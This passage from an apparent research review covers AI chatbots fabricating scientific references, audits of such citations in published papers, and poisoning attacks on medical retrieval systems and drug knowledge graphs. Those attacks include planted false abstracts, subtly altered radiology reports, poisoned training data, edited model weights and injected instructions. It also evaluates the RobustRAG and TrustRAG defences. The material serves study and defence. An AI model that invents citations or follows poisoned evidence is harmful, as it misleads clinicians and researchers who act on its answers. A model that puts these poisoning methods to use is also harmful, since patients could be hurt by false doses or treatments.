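| Gemini | 53 | 27 | 56 | 45 |
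| Perplexity | 55 | 35 | 47 | 61 |

Grok gave a correct Google Scholar link but no correct PubMed ID for at least 200 references, which means that many of its errors involved real papers. Its complete-miss rate was 11 percent, compared with 79 percent for Gemini. Perplexity is built around web search but did almost as badly as Gemini on identifiers, perhaps because the model writes out numbers that it hasn't seen on any page.

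Gao and colleagues also conclude that asking the chatbots to confirm their references didn't help, but they don't report how accurate the references were beforehand, so the effect is unclear. The models are no longer current, and paid versions may have done better.

Other evidence suggests that search does help. Asai, who led the work on OpenScholar, said in a 2025 *Nature* article (excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*) that GPT-5 got 39 percent of citations wrong without internet access. OpenScholar, which retrieves papers before it writes, cited about as accurately as human experts in the comparison described earlier.

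A dedicated literature tool should rarely invent a paper, because its citations start as records in an index. A deep research agent has more opportunities to invent one, because its reports contain many references. If each reference had a hypothetical 1 percent chance of being fabricated, 45 percent of reports with 60 references would contain at least one fabricated reference.

### How many fabricated references reach print

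Topaz has led two audits of published papers. The first appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026 and covered 2.47 million papers from PubMed Central, a US archive of full-text biomedical research. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, the team checked 97.1 million references and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. A reference counted as fabricated if its title was missing from the four databases that Topaz and colleagues later used to test the models. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

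The second audit appeared in PNAS in October 2026 and covered 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that the audit flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers, out of 21.6 million references with a DOI. Two experts reviewed a sample of 400 flagged references and confirmed that 85.8 percent were fabricated. At that rate, about 970 of the 1,135 would be fabricated.

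The table shows how many papers per 10,000 contained at least one fabricated reference. The *Lancet* figures are converted from those in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). "Early 2026" covers seven weeks in the *Lancet* audit and three months in the PNAS audit.

| Period | Biomedical papers (*Lancet*) | Science and engineering papers (PNAS) |
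|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| 2025 | 21.8 | 15.4 |
| Early 2026 | 36.1 | 23.0 |

News reports often confuse these figures with the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which is higher because one paper can contain several. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* gives both. Biomedicine had about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. Dividing by the share of papers affected gives about 1.1 fabricated references per affected paper in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026, so both the share of papers affected and the average number of fabricated references in each rose.

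In science and engineering, 27 of the 619 affected papers contained more than a third of the fabricated references. Physics had the highest share of affected papers, at 25.6 per 10,000, and chemistry the lowest, at 4.3.

Both audits probably missed many cases. According to Practical Neurology, the *Lancet* audit estimated how many of the references it flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references it missed. The audit also excluded references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper might well lack.

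In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a much larger estimate. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. They measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level before language models came into wide use, without trying to decide whether each unmatched reference was fabricated. In August 2025 the excess was 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law.

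For PubMed Central, this means about 8,140 fabricated references in one month, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit flagged in more than three years. The audit excluded references without identifiers, which may explain much of the difference. Any other change since 2022 that made real references harder to match would also raise Zhao and colleagues' figure, though they tried to remove websites and other non-academic sources.

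Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found that 85.3 percent of the fabricated references remained. Business News This Week reports that another study by Topaz's team found 37.2 fabricated references per 10,000 papers among medRxiv preprints and 16.4 among peer-reviewed articles. Correction during review is probably too rare to explain that gap, which may exist because the worst preprints never get published.

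Publishers have corrected few of the affected papers. The Decoder reports that 98.4 percent of those in the *Lancet* audit had received no response from their publishers. Only two of the 619 papers in the PNAS audit had been retracted.

### Whether AI is responsible

Neither audit proves that AI wrote the fabricated references. The *Lancet* letter, whose opening appears in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, also lists paper mills and deliberate misconduct as possible causes. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) similarly notes about the PNAS audit that authors also make mistakes without AI.

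Zhao and colleagues have better evidence, though it is still indirect. The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022 and then rose in all four collections. On arXiv, it rose more in subfields where the wording of abstracts suggested heavier use of language models, and the same pattern held for individual papers. The correlation between subfields was 0.44, so estimated AI use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between them. Language models are probably the main cause of the increase, but a reader can't assume that a model wrote any particular fabricated reference.

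ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but the steepest rise began in mid-2024. According to The Decoder, the *Lancet* researchers attribute the delay to the 100 to 200 days that papers usually take to get published. That can't explain the same delay on preprint servers, where papers appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research assistants, which became common later, may have contributed by generating citations automatically, though the timing alone can't establish this. If they did contribute, search might have made each reference less likely to be invented but led authors to accept many more references unchecked.

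### Software that checks references

Both audits recommend having a program look up every reference before a paper goes to reviewers. According to 李 and 梅, a spokesperson for the *Science* journals said that the journals already use automated checks and hadn't found any fabricated references in their published papers. Authors and readers can use such software too. The Decoder mentions CiteAudit, an open-source checker, and says that work on it showed how poorly commercial language models detect fabricated references.

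False alarms are the main difficulty in detecting fabricated references, which are so rare that even a very accurate checker can wrongly flag more real references than it catches fabricated ones. If a program had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the references in the *Lancet* audit, it would have raised about 9,700 false alarms, compared with the 4,046 references the team classified as fabricated. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Topaz said this was the hardest technical problem. His team added several stages of checking, including a language model and human reviewers, and he put the final accuracy at 91 percent.

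A checker also needs a rule for references with wrong details. Rejecting every reference with a mismatched identifier would flag many real papers, like those in Gao and colleagues' results, but accepting any reference with a real title would let invented co-authors through. The checker should report these problems separately and suggest the correct record.

Checking that a reference exists doesn't show whether it supports the claim it is cited for. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a retracted paper on China's space industry that had errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references and cited a Chinese government policy on eye health. That policy document presumably exists, so a program that checked only whether references exist would have accepted the citation. Zhao and colleagues didn't count real papers cited for claims they don't make in their audit, but they think such citations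 are more common than fabricated references and much harder to detect.

### Papers that journals have retracted

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested whether models can recognise retracted papers without searching. Thelwall asked three open models about 161 papers retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. He chose papers that had received a lot of attention online, which gave the models the best chance of knowing about the retractions.

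OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B recognised 29 of the 161 retractions (18 percent), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16 percent) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12 percent). All three missed 125 of them. The models often replied that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, so they had apparently looked for a notice in the text instead of drawing on their training data. When they recognised a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reason for it.

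An earlier study by Thelwall's group suggested that open models might never consider a paper's retraction when answering a relevant question. A doctor asking about falls wouldn't normally ask whether each study had been retracted, so a real user would probably get worse results than the 12 to 18 percent.

The models falsely claimed a retraction in only 55 of about 49,000 usable answers about full papers that hadn't been retracted. One answer included a complete invented notice that accused the paper's authors of plagiarism. But the models couldn't find bad papers by reading them. When Thelwall asked whether the papers contained clear errors in their methods, Gemma's answer was yes for at least 97 percent of the papers in every journal.

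The comparison papers accidentally included three retracted papers, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. The models recognised these as retracted in eight of nine answers, so a label in the title works well as long as it reaches the model.

An assistant can miss a retraction in several ways. Journals often publish the retraction notice as a separate document, so a search for sleeping pills and falls may return a retracted trial without the notice. The assistant may also have stored the paper before it was retracted, or may be using a preprint or another copy that nobody has labelled. OpenScholar attaches the paper's title to every passage, so a retraction label in the title would appear with each passage, but only once someone had updated the stored titles.

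An assistant can rely less on such labels if it uses a retraction feed, which is a regularly updated list of retracted papers. Retraction Watch compiles data on retractions, and Thelwall's sample came from one of its lists. Just before it answers, the assistant can compare the DOI of every paper it is about to cite with the list, and remove any paper that appears there or warn the user. This check doesn't depend on the model's memory or the age of the stored copy.

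The check can still fail if the DOI is missing or wrong, as many of the chatbots' DOIs were in Gao and colleagues' test. It also can't catch a bad paper until the journal retracts it, and Cureus took sixteen months to retract the study that cited bixonimania. Nor does it catch a review that relies on a retracted trial, because the review itself isn't on the list, so the assistant could repeat the trial's result without ever opening the trial.

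### When assistants find the errors again

Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, so a fabricated reference in a published paper can get its own entry and start to look like a real work. In all four collections, Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of references that matched such entries but no real publication. In a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Audit finds 3,000 biomedical papers with fake citations amid AI surge*, Topaz said that other papers, including systematic reviews that inform medical care, already cite some of the fabricated references.

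This also makes fabricated references harder to count. The *Lancet* audit treated a reference as real if Google Scholar listed its title, and Zhao and colleagues did so if several papers had cited the same title, so an invented paper could pass either test once enough authors had copied the reference.

Models could also learn fabricated references from published papers during training, but there is little sign of this so far. Of the passages that Topaz and colleagues gave the 26 models, 50 had originally contained a known fabricated reference. If the models had learned these references, they might have repeated them, but their answers had almost none of the same identifiers, and the titles were not very similar. When the models invented a paper, it was usually a different one. However, many of the original fabrications may have appeared too late to be in the models' training data. None of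 the models could search, so the test also doesn't show whether an assistant would find a fabricated reference in an index.

Outside the scientific literature, one experimenter deliberately set up a similar loop. *Publier de fausses statistiques pour être cité dans les LLM* (2026) describes a website with more than 50,000 pages of invented statistics, which its creator generated in March 2026 for about $50. Google removed nearly all the pages from its search within a month, but ChatGPT and other models kept citing them for seven months. More than 330 other websites linked to the pages, and the creator says academic research cited them too. These are the creator's own figures, from a LinkedIn post.

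Bixonimania is a closer comparison, because a journal article cited Osmanovic Thunström's preprints and chatbots repeated their claims. But she wrote the false papers herself rather than using fabricated references that were already in print.

An attacker could post a preprint under an invented title that other papers already cite. If an index matched those citations to the preprint, it would start with more citations than a new paper normally has, and could rank higher in tools such as OpenScholar and Consensus. None of these studies tested whether an index would make that match. An index could guard against it by comparing dates, since a paper posted in 2026 can't be the one cited in 2024 unless an earlier version existed.

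## Why specialised fields carry different risks

A false document may seem more dangerous in a specialised field than on the general web. Most scientific subjects have few papers and few readers who can spot an error, and someone may base a treatment on the answer. But the scientific literature also has editors, permanent records and expert readers, which most websites lack. It helps to separate the chance that an attack succeeds from the harm it then does:

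$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{success}) \times \text{harm if it succeeds}$$

A false date in medieval history may be easy to plant in the literature and do little damage. A false dose for a common sleeping pill could kill someone, though it would be harder to plant because so many papers give the correct dose.

### Few papers on a narrow term

A planted document is most effective when few other documents cover the same subject, as the retrieval experiments and the bixonimania case showed, and medicine has many such subjects. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, counted medical terms in The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. In the paper's supplementary information, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, and specific medication names are among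 the rarest. Most of the medical terms came from PubMed abstracts and full-text papers, so an assistant that searches the same literature probably faces a similar imbalance.

Suppose only two genuine papers cover how a new pill interacts with a rarely prescribed drug. A single planted paper would then make up a third of the relevant evidence, even if the assistant keeps 20 papers.

The general web has neglected subjects too, and attackers have exploited them with fictitious restaurants and fitness trackers. The risk depends on how many true documents address the question. Specialised fields are riskier in this respect only if more of their questions have few such documents, which seems likely because researchers spend much of their time on new questions.

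### One false abstract in a drug database

Software that builds a database from abstracts may record a weak paper's claim as fact, even though a careful reader could discount it. One such database is a knowledge graph, which links drugs, diseases and genes according to the relationships that papers report. Researchers use these graphs to look for existing drugs that might treat a disease.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, tested what one false abstract could do to a graph built from 3,818,528 papers. The graph contained 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. It works roughly like this:

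1. Software finds the names of drugs, diseases and genes in each sentence.
2. It uses the words that connect two names to identify a relationship, such as "treats" or "inhibits".
3. If sentences about the same pair disagree, the most common relationship wins and becomes the link.
4. Another program gives every drug, disease and gene an embedding, and ranks drugs by their relevance to a disease.

The vote in step 3 protects well-studied drug-disease pairs, because a hundred true sentences outvote a false one. But if no other paper has connected a drug with a disease, a false sentence linking them is the only vote.

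In step 4, one of the three ranking methods tested calculates relevance by multiplying the embeddings of the drug (*u*), the relationship (*r*) and the disease (*v*), position by position, and adding up the results:

$$\text{relevance} = \sum_i u_i \, r_i \, v_i$$

Training adjusts the embeddings so that recorded links get high relevance scores. If a drug's embedding is (0.1, 0.9), the disease's is (0.9, 0.1) and the relationship's is (1, 1), the relevance score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If training on a false link moves the drug's embedding to (0.7, 0.5), the score rises to 0.63 + 0.05 = 0.68. When a drug has few true links, there is little other training data to counteract this shift.

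Yang, Xu and colleagues first inserted single false links directly into the graph. This raised the share of drugs ranked in the top ten for the target disease from 1.9 to 64.3 percent, and the share ranked first from 0.3 to 48.2 percent.

They then tested whether extraction software would accept a false link from a text. They took real abstracts, swapped in the names of 2,000 unconnected drug–disease pairs, and ran four extraction programs on them. Each program accepted at least 30 percent of the false links. Even when they randomly replaced 60 percent of the words, which left the abstracts barely readable, each program still accepted at least 20 percent.

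The full attack, called Scorpius, uses a language model to write a fluent abstract. The abstract doesn't have to mention the attacker's target disease, because a link to something nearby in the graph can be enough. In the paper's example, the false abstract describes a study of clogged arteries in mice and mentions in passing that the drug pregabalin inhibits elastin, a protein. The target is apparently pterygium, a growth on the eye, so a search for papers on pregabalin and pterygium would miss the abstract.

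With one abstract, Scorpius moved 71.3 percent of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. Inserting links directly should give the upper limit, but the result for that was 64.3 percent. The 71.3 percent therefore probably covers only pairs that already ranked in the top 1,000, which puts a drug in the top 6 percent.

The main tests used 400 pairs, based on the 80 drugs that medical abstracts mention most often. Rare and new drugs were even more vulnerable, which is the best direct evidence that neglected subjects are easier to poison. But the study measured positions in a graph, not an assistant's answers. An assistant that reads the papers might weigh one odd abstract against others. One that queries such a graph would receive the false ranking without the text behind it.

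### Small changes that alter the meaning

In a radiology report, changing "acute" to "chronic" can make an emergency look like something to check in six months. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) describes M³Att, an attack based on changes like this. It targets systems that receive a medical image, find the most similar stored image, and give that image's written report to a model as evidence.

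The attacker rewrites stored reports to make a finding sound milder or more serious, name a similar-looking disease, or change the advice at the end. Slight changes to the stored images make them match more searches. Chest X-rays look much alike, so the attacker can aim at typical images without knowing which patient's X-ray a doctor will submit. The main tests used 40 altered entries, less than 1 percent of each collection.

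Performance fell by an average of 8.78 percent across all models and tasks, including many questions for which the system never retrieved an altered entry. The table shows results for yes-or-no questions about one collection of chest X-rays, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The clean scores are averages over several search models, and the attacked scores are for one of them.

| Model | No search | Clean search | Search under attack | Only questions that retrieved an altered entry |
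|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 73.2 | 63.5 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.0 | 37.8 | 36.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 22.7 | 40.6 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 28.7 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-Med | 66.0 | 65.9 | 55.4 | 23.3 |

Models that read an altered report never did better than models without search, and usually did worse. However, the last column covers only some of the questions, and those may have been harder to begin with.

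Yang, Zheng and colleagues say they chose subtle changes because models have enough medical knowledge to correct or reject crude errors. If so, medicine has an advantage over subjects where models have less knowledge. But they give this as a reason for their design and don't test it by comparing crude errors with subtle ones. Their attack, M³Att, did more damage than an older text-only attack in most tests, which fits the claim, but the two attacks also differ in other ways.

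An older experiment suggests otherwise. In their 2024 test of biomedical questions, Bondarenko and Viehweger used a very crude error. For yes-or-no questions, they had a language model rewrite the evidence to support the opposite answer. The models that read this false text answered most questions wrongly, and their accuracy depended much more on which model had written the text than on which model read it. Averaged over the four models that read it, accuracy was 28 percent when Google's Gemma 2 had written the text and 4 percent when Meta's Llama 3.1 had. But these models had instructions to trust the text, so they were unlikely to correct it.

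The newest test, in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026), used only subtle errors. A language model wrote one misleading text for each of several thousand medical exam questions. Some texts were passages of evidence, such as an excerpt from an outdated guideline or a reversed warning about who shouldn't take a drug. Others were faulty chains of reasoning. Three AI judges then voted on which texts were subtly wrong.

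With the false evidence, accuracy fell from 85.7 to 33.3 percent. Faulty reasoning lowered it less, from 86.2 to 59.1 percent. The judges had removed unconvincing texts, so an average forgery would probably do less damage. Each question also came with only one text, so the models had no true passages to compare it with. These conditions favour the attacker, but a model's medical knowledge clearly doesn't reliably protect it from a well-chosen error.

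None of these studies made equally small changes to general documents, where a small error can also change the meaning, as a wrong digit does in a train timetable. The tests therefore show that small changes to medical text are dangerous, but not that they are harder to detect than similar changes in other subjects.

### Readers who can spot the error

Thousands of owners know enough to dispute a false claim about a popular phone, but perhaps only a few dozen specialists could dispute one about a particular protein, and most of them will never see the assistant's answer. The number of qualified readers matters less if they can't recognise a forgery. Human evaluators in the Scorpius study couldn't easily tell its false abstracts from human-written ones, and a detector based on GPT-4 missed 78.2 percent of the false abstracts at a strict setting.

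In Zhang, Zeng and Xin's study, medically trained auditors confirmed that 93.9 percent of the accepted texts were plausible and supported a wrong answer. They also identified the intended wrong option in all 128 cases that had one. So people with medical training can work out which answer a false text is meant to support, at least when they know that something is wrong with it, but a doctor using an assistant doesn't get that warning.

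Readers in the Scorpius study could learn little from the quality of the writing, so an expert has to rely on knowledge of the subject. A doctor would question a trial reporting that a strong sedative made older people steadier on their feet. A modest result in the expected direction would get much less scrutiny, as happened when three dermatologists cited a bixonimania preprint that supported their own findings.

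### From an answer to a treatment or an experiment

Attack success rates treat all false answers alike, but a wrong drug name in a history of medicine matters less than the same error in a prescription. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, built a medical benchmark that rates each answer's potential harm from 0 to 4. With *N* for the number of attacked questions, their Clinical Harm Event Rate is the share of answers at or above a chosen severity *k*:

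$$\text{CHER}_k = \frac{\text{number of answers with severity} \geq k}{N}$$

They count an attack as successful at severity 2 or higher and as a serious clinical harm at severity 3 or higher. Suppose 40 of 100 answers reach severity 2, and 15 of those reach severity 3. A defence that corrects 20 of the 25 answers that stay at severity 2 lowers the attack success rate from 40 to 20 percent but prevents no serious harm.

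Lee and colleagues tested 13 models and found that the two measures can diverge. Some attacks put hostile instructions in the user's question and others put them in a retrieved document. When the instructions were in a document, a larger share of the failures were moderate rather than severe. These ratings are uncertain because a language model assigned them. Its output was unusable in more than a quarter of cases, which the researchers counted as unsafe. This is cautious for a safety test but probably inflates the failure rates.

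Mistakes can have serious consequences outside medicine too. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe wrong reaction conditions that cause an explosion in a chemistry laboratory, flawed materials data that lead a model to recommend an unsafe alloy, and altered geological records that lead to badly designed infrastructure. These cases are hypothetical and have no measured success rates. For law, Xian and colleagues did run a small retrieval test, in which planted documents usually ranked highly.

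The harm from a false answer depends more on what the reader does next than on which collection the assistant searched. Most research answers don't lead straight to action. A laboratory normally tests a drug that a graph recommends before anyone gives it to patients, so a false ranking is more likely to waste months of work than to harm a patient. But a doctor who asks about a dose during a consultation may act on the answer within minutes, and so may a member of the public who asks a chatbot with web search the same question.

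### Poisoned training data and poisoned search

An attacker can also corrupt a medical model before its release by planting false text where developers collect training data. Alber and colleagues simulated this by adding medical misinformation to The Pile, a training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, false text making up 0.001 percent of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the poisoned model still passed standard medical exams, so a developer who relied on exams wouldn't have noticed the poisoning.

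In a collection the size of the one used for Scorpius, 0.001 percent would be 38 abstracts, while Scorpius needed one. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Alber and colleagues measured harmful answers and Scorpius changed the ranking of one drug. But they illustrate that an attack on search only has to get the right document into the results, whereas poisoned training data has to influence the model alongside everything else it learns from.

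For a doctor, the main difference between a planted paper and a falsehood the model absorbed in training is that the assistant cites the planted paper. She can open it, look up its authors and ask colleagues about it. The absorbed falsehood comes with no source to check, or with a citation to a paper that doesn't support it.

Search may not repair a poisoned model. *Data Poisoning*, a blog post by the market intelligence company AMPLYFI, reports that retrieval, better prompts and further training were not enough to prevent misinformation from deliberately corrupted models. It also puts the cost of an attack at under $1,000. The post is a vendor's summary of the research, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, a research assistant built on a poisoned model could retrieve only sound papers and still give a false answer. Model poisoning and planted papers might also reinforce each other,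 since a model corrupted with false information about a drug has lost the knowledge needed to reject a planted paper.

Someone with access to the model doesn't need to poison any data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports that changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, was enough to insert false biomedical facts. The researchers checked 1,025 of these facts and found that the model still did well on other biomedical tasks. Good general performance is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate about any particular drug.

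### What specialised literature has in its favour

It is harder for an attacker to get content into a curated index than onto the open web. If the index includes only certain journals, the attacker must get a whole paper past at least one editor, which takes time and may fail.

The Scorpius study offers some direct evidence that relying on peer-reviewed papers helps. Yang, Xu and colleagues built one graph from peer-reviewed articles and another of the same size from preprints on the server bioRxiv. When the attacker promoted a drug for one disease, the preprint graph was more vulnerable at all three levels of defence they tested. When the attacker promoted a drug for all diseases at once, it was more vulnerable only at the lowest level. The researchers attribute the difference to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. Larger graphs and those with more kinds of information also resisted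 attacks better, so narrowing an index can also make it more vulnerable. The researchers added the false paper to both collections themselves, so these results don't account for the difficulty of getting it published.

Permanent identifiers make a false paper easier to remove. A DOI stays with a paper, so the operator of an index can look for every copy after a retraction, and two assistants can confirm they are citing the same work. Identifiers don't show that a paper is true, and chatbots often get them wrong, but most web pages have no equivalent and can change without any public record.

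Retraction records also publicly list work that journals no longer stand behind. Retractions can be slow, as the bixonimania case showed, but the general web often has no equivalent announcement.

Systematic reviews have a further safeguard, because researchers decide in advance which studies qualify, how to judge their quality and which outcomes count. An assistant that followed such a protocol for the doctor's question would count falls and fractures and ignore an invented "dawn sway score", however many planted papers reported it. It would also have to examine each trial's methods, so an attacker would need more than a plausible abstract. But protocols are often public, so a forger could design a fake trial to meet every criterion. Systematic reviews can also take months, while most users want an answer in a minute or two.

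Expert users may be the strongest protection, at least within their own field. A sleep researcher knows the main trials and would notice if an assistant left them out. But the same researcher may be no better than anyone else at judging a paper on bone density, and people probably turn to an assistant most often for subjects they don't know well.

Xian and colleagues tested domain-trained retrievers and showed that specialised search technology isn't a safeguard in itself. Strict filtering worked better in the Scorpius study, where the strongest defence blocked much of the attack, but it also discarded many real links and made the graph less useful.

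### Medical benchmarks since March 2026

In their March 2026 review, Chaturvedi and colleagues wrote that no established benchmark existed for poisoned retrieval in biomedicine, and urgently called for one. Lee and colleagues had released the MPIB benchmark a month earlier, but only 582 of its 9,697 items (6 percent) have hostile instructions in a retrieved document. These items already include the planted document, so the benchmark does not test the search itself, apart from a supporting check with three general retrievers. Lee and colleagues state that MPIB is not a full test of a system's security.

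Zhang, Zeng and Xin's benchmark of October 2026 fits the description better. It has 4,445 poisoned items and uses clean exam questions as controls, which helps separate the poison's effect from the question's difficulty. However, it is too new to be called established, and it also gives the misleading text directly to the model. The table shows which steps the medical studies cover.

| Study | Searches for the planted material | Tests the model's answer |
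|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | yes | no |
| Bondarenko and Viehweger | no | yes |
| Lee and colleagues | only in a supporting check | yes |
| Yang, Zheng and colleagues | yes, by image | yes |
| Zhang, Zeng and Xin | no | yes |

Biomedicine has benchmarks for poisoned evidence, but neither of the two new ones tracks a planted text paper from the search index to the model's answer. Combining a high retrieval rate from one study with a high error rate from another would be misleading, because the documents that rank highest aren't necessarily the ones that cause a model to answer wrongly.

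### A fair comparison with general search

All five studies in the table also lack a general collection to compare with. To find out whether specialised literature is riskier, researchers would have to run the same attack on both kinds and keep everything else equal. They would need two collections of the same size, one general and one specialised, with the same retriever, reranker and model. They would then match the questions on three things:

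- how many true documents answer each question
- how often the model answers correctly without searching
- how long the question is, since length may affect retrieval.

The planted documents would have to be equal in number and writing quality, and make changes of the same size, such as altering one number.

For each question, the researchers would record whether the system retrieved the planted document and whether the answer adopted the false claim. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) adds two useful measurements: whether the answer endorses the false claim or only contains its words, and how a defence changes answers when nobody is attacking. The first matters because an assistant may repeat a claim to reject it. Medical experts and ordinary users could then judge the same answers, which would show how much expertise helps.

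If the collections no longer differed once the questions had equal numbers of true documents, the problem would be neglected subjects rather than specialised fields as such. A second round could drop the matching and use a real curated index and the real web to measure how much editors and retractions help. Each group would need about 385 questions to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 50 and 60 percent.

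The closest comparison comes from computer security. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents among 67,941 posts from a question-and-answer site for security specialists and among 96,561 Wikipedia articles, using the same search set-up for both. One document in each pair connects to the subject, and the other contains the harmful advice. Thornton counted an attack as successful only if the search returned both documents for the target question and the pair stayed hidden, appearing for fewer than 30 percent of harmless questions.

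| Collection | Search returned both documents | Stayed hidden | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security site | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Wikipedia | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Wikipedia was more vulnerable than the specialised site when judged by retrieval alone. Thornton's full definition reverses that result, but only because of a single attack. A further 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles gave the same pattern: the search always returned both documents, and they never stayed hidden. Staying hidden helps an attacker avoid detection, but it makes no difference to a user who has already received the harmful advice.

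Thornton attributes the results to vocabulary, because words about hacking stand out more in an encyclopaedia than on a security site. The number of competing documents may explain the results just as well. All the attacks concerned computer security, on which the specialist site has thousands of posts and Wikipedia presumably has few articles, so the planted documents had less competition in Wikipedia. To tell the two explanations apart, he would also have to plant false documents on a subject that Wikipedia covers well and the security site doesn't.

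## Defences across the whole system and how they hold up

Most of the defences described so far each work against one kind of attack. For example, comparing a PDF's text with a picture of its pages exposes hidden instructions, and a retraction feed catches papers that journals have withdrawn. But developers can't foresee every way into a corpus, so some defences are meant to limit the damage from false documents that do reach the model.

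### Answering from one passage at a time

An ordinary assistant gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so one planted passage can change how the model treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that keeps the passages apart. In the simplest version, the model answers the question separately from each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage is irrelevant, and a program then combines the answers.

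Two correct answers may use different words, so one version of RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword instead of counting identical answers. It gives only the most common keywords to the model, which writes the final answer from them. Each keyword counts once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it within an answer.

The other version suits longer answers. For each passage, the model gives every possible next word a probability. The program adds up each word's probabilities across the passages and picks the word with the highest total. No probability can exceed 1, which limits the influence of any single passage.

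For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the answer will stay correct whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of planted passages, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. The proof is easiest to follow for a simple vote. Let *v₁* be the number of genuine passages that support the leading answer, *v₂* the number that support the runner-up, and *k* the number of planted passages. The leading answer is certain to win if:

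$$v_1 - v_2 > k$$

The attacker's best move is to give all *k* votes to the runner-up, and under this condition that isn't enough.

On RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 percent of questions correctly with no attack, and ordinary RAG answered 69 percent. RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer for 38 percent of the questions. Against PoisonedRAG and hidden instructions, it reduced attack success rates from over 90 percent to about 10 percent. The tests used old models and mostly assumed very few planted passages, such as one in ten.

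### A vote on the sleeping pill

Suppose the assistant retrieves ten papers on the sleeping pill and falls. Seven are genuine and find that the pill raises the risk, and three are planted and deny it. The attacker can't change the result of the vote by rewriting the planted papers, because they can give any other answer at most three votes against the genuine papers' seven.

If the doctor asks how the pill interacts with a rarely prescribed drug, and the assistant finds two genuine papers and three planted ones, the false answer wins by three votes to two. Xiang and colleagues point out that when planted documents outnumber the useful genuine ones, neither a person nor a machine could reliably find the right answer from the documents alone.

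The first question is also less safe than it looks, because only papers that answer the question are counted in the vote. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of retrieved documents don't directly contain the answer. At that rate, only about two of the seven genuine papers would be counted, and the three planted papers would win again. Disagreement among the genuine papers also weakens the guarantee. If five find a risk and two don't, the lead is three, and three planted papers can force a tie.

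A simple vote also gives a survey of 40 patients as much weight as a trial of 4,000. If one paper shows that the pill slows people's reactions and another links slow reactions to falls, a model that reads them separately may miss the connection. RobustRAG can group passages together, but one planted passage can then corrupt its group's answer.

### Filtering by agreement and memory

Zhou and colleagues' TrustRAG filters retrieved documents in two stages. Texts that an attacker generates for the same question tend to have similar embeddings, so the first stage sorts the documents into two clusters and removes the one whose embeddings are suspiciously close together. It also checks for shared wording, which helps it avoid discarding a genuine document that falls in the same cluster as a planted one.

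In the second stage, the model writes down information about the question from its memory and compares this with the remaining documents. It discards irrelevant or conflicting material, then decides whether its memory or the documents are more reliable.

The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions with a small Llama 3.1 model.

| Planted share of the retrieved documents | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
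|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 2% |

As expected from the voting example, RobustRAG did worse as the share of planted documents grew. TrustRAG's accuracy hardly changed. It answered 83 percent of questions correctly when every retrieved document was planted, and 82 percent when none were. With only planted documents to draw on, the model must have been relying on what it learned in training.

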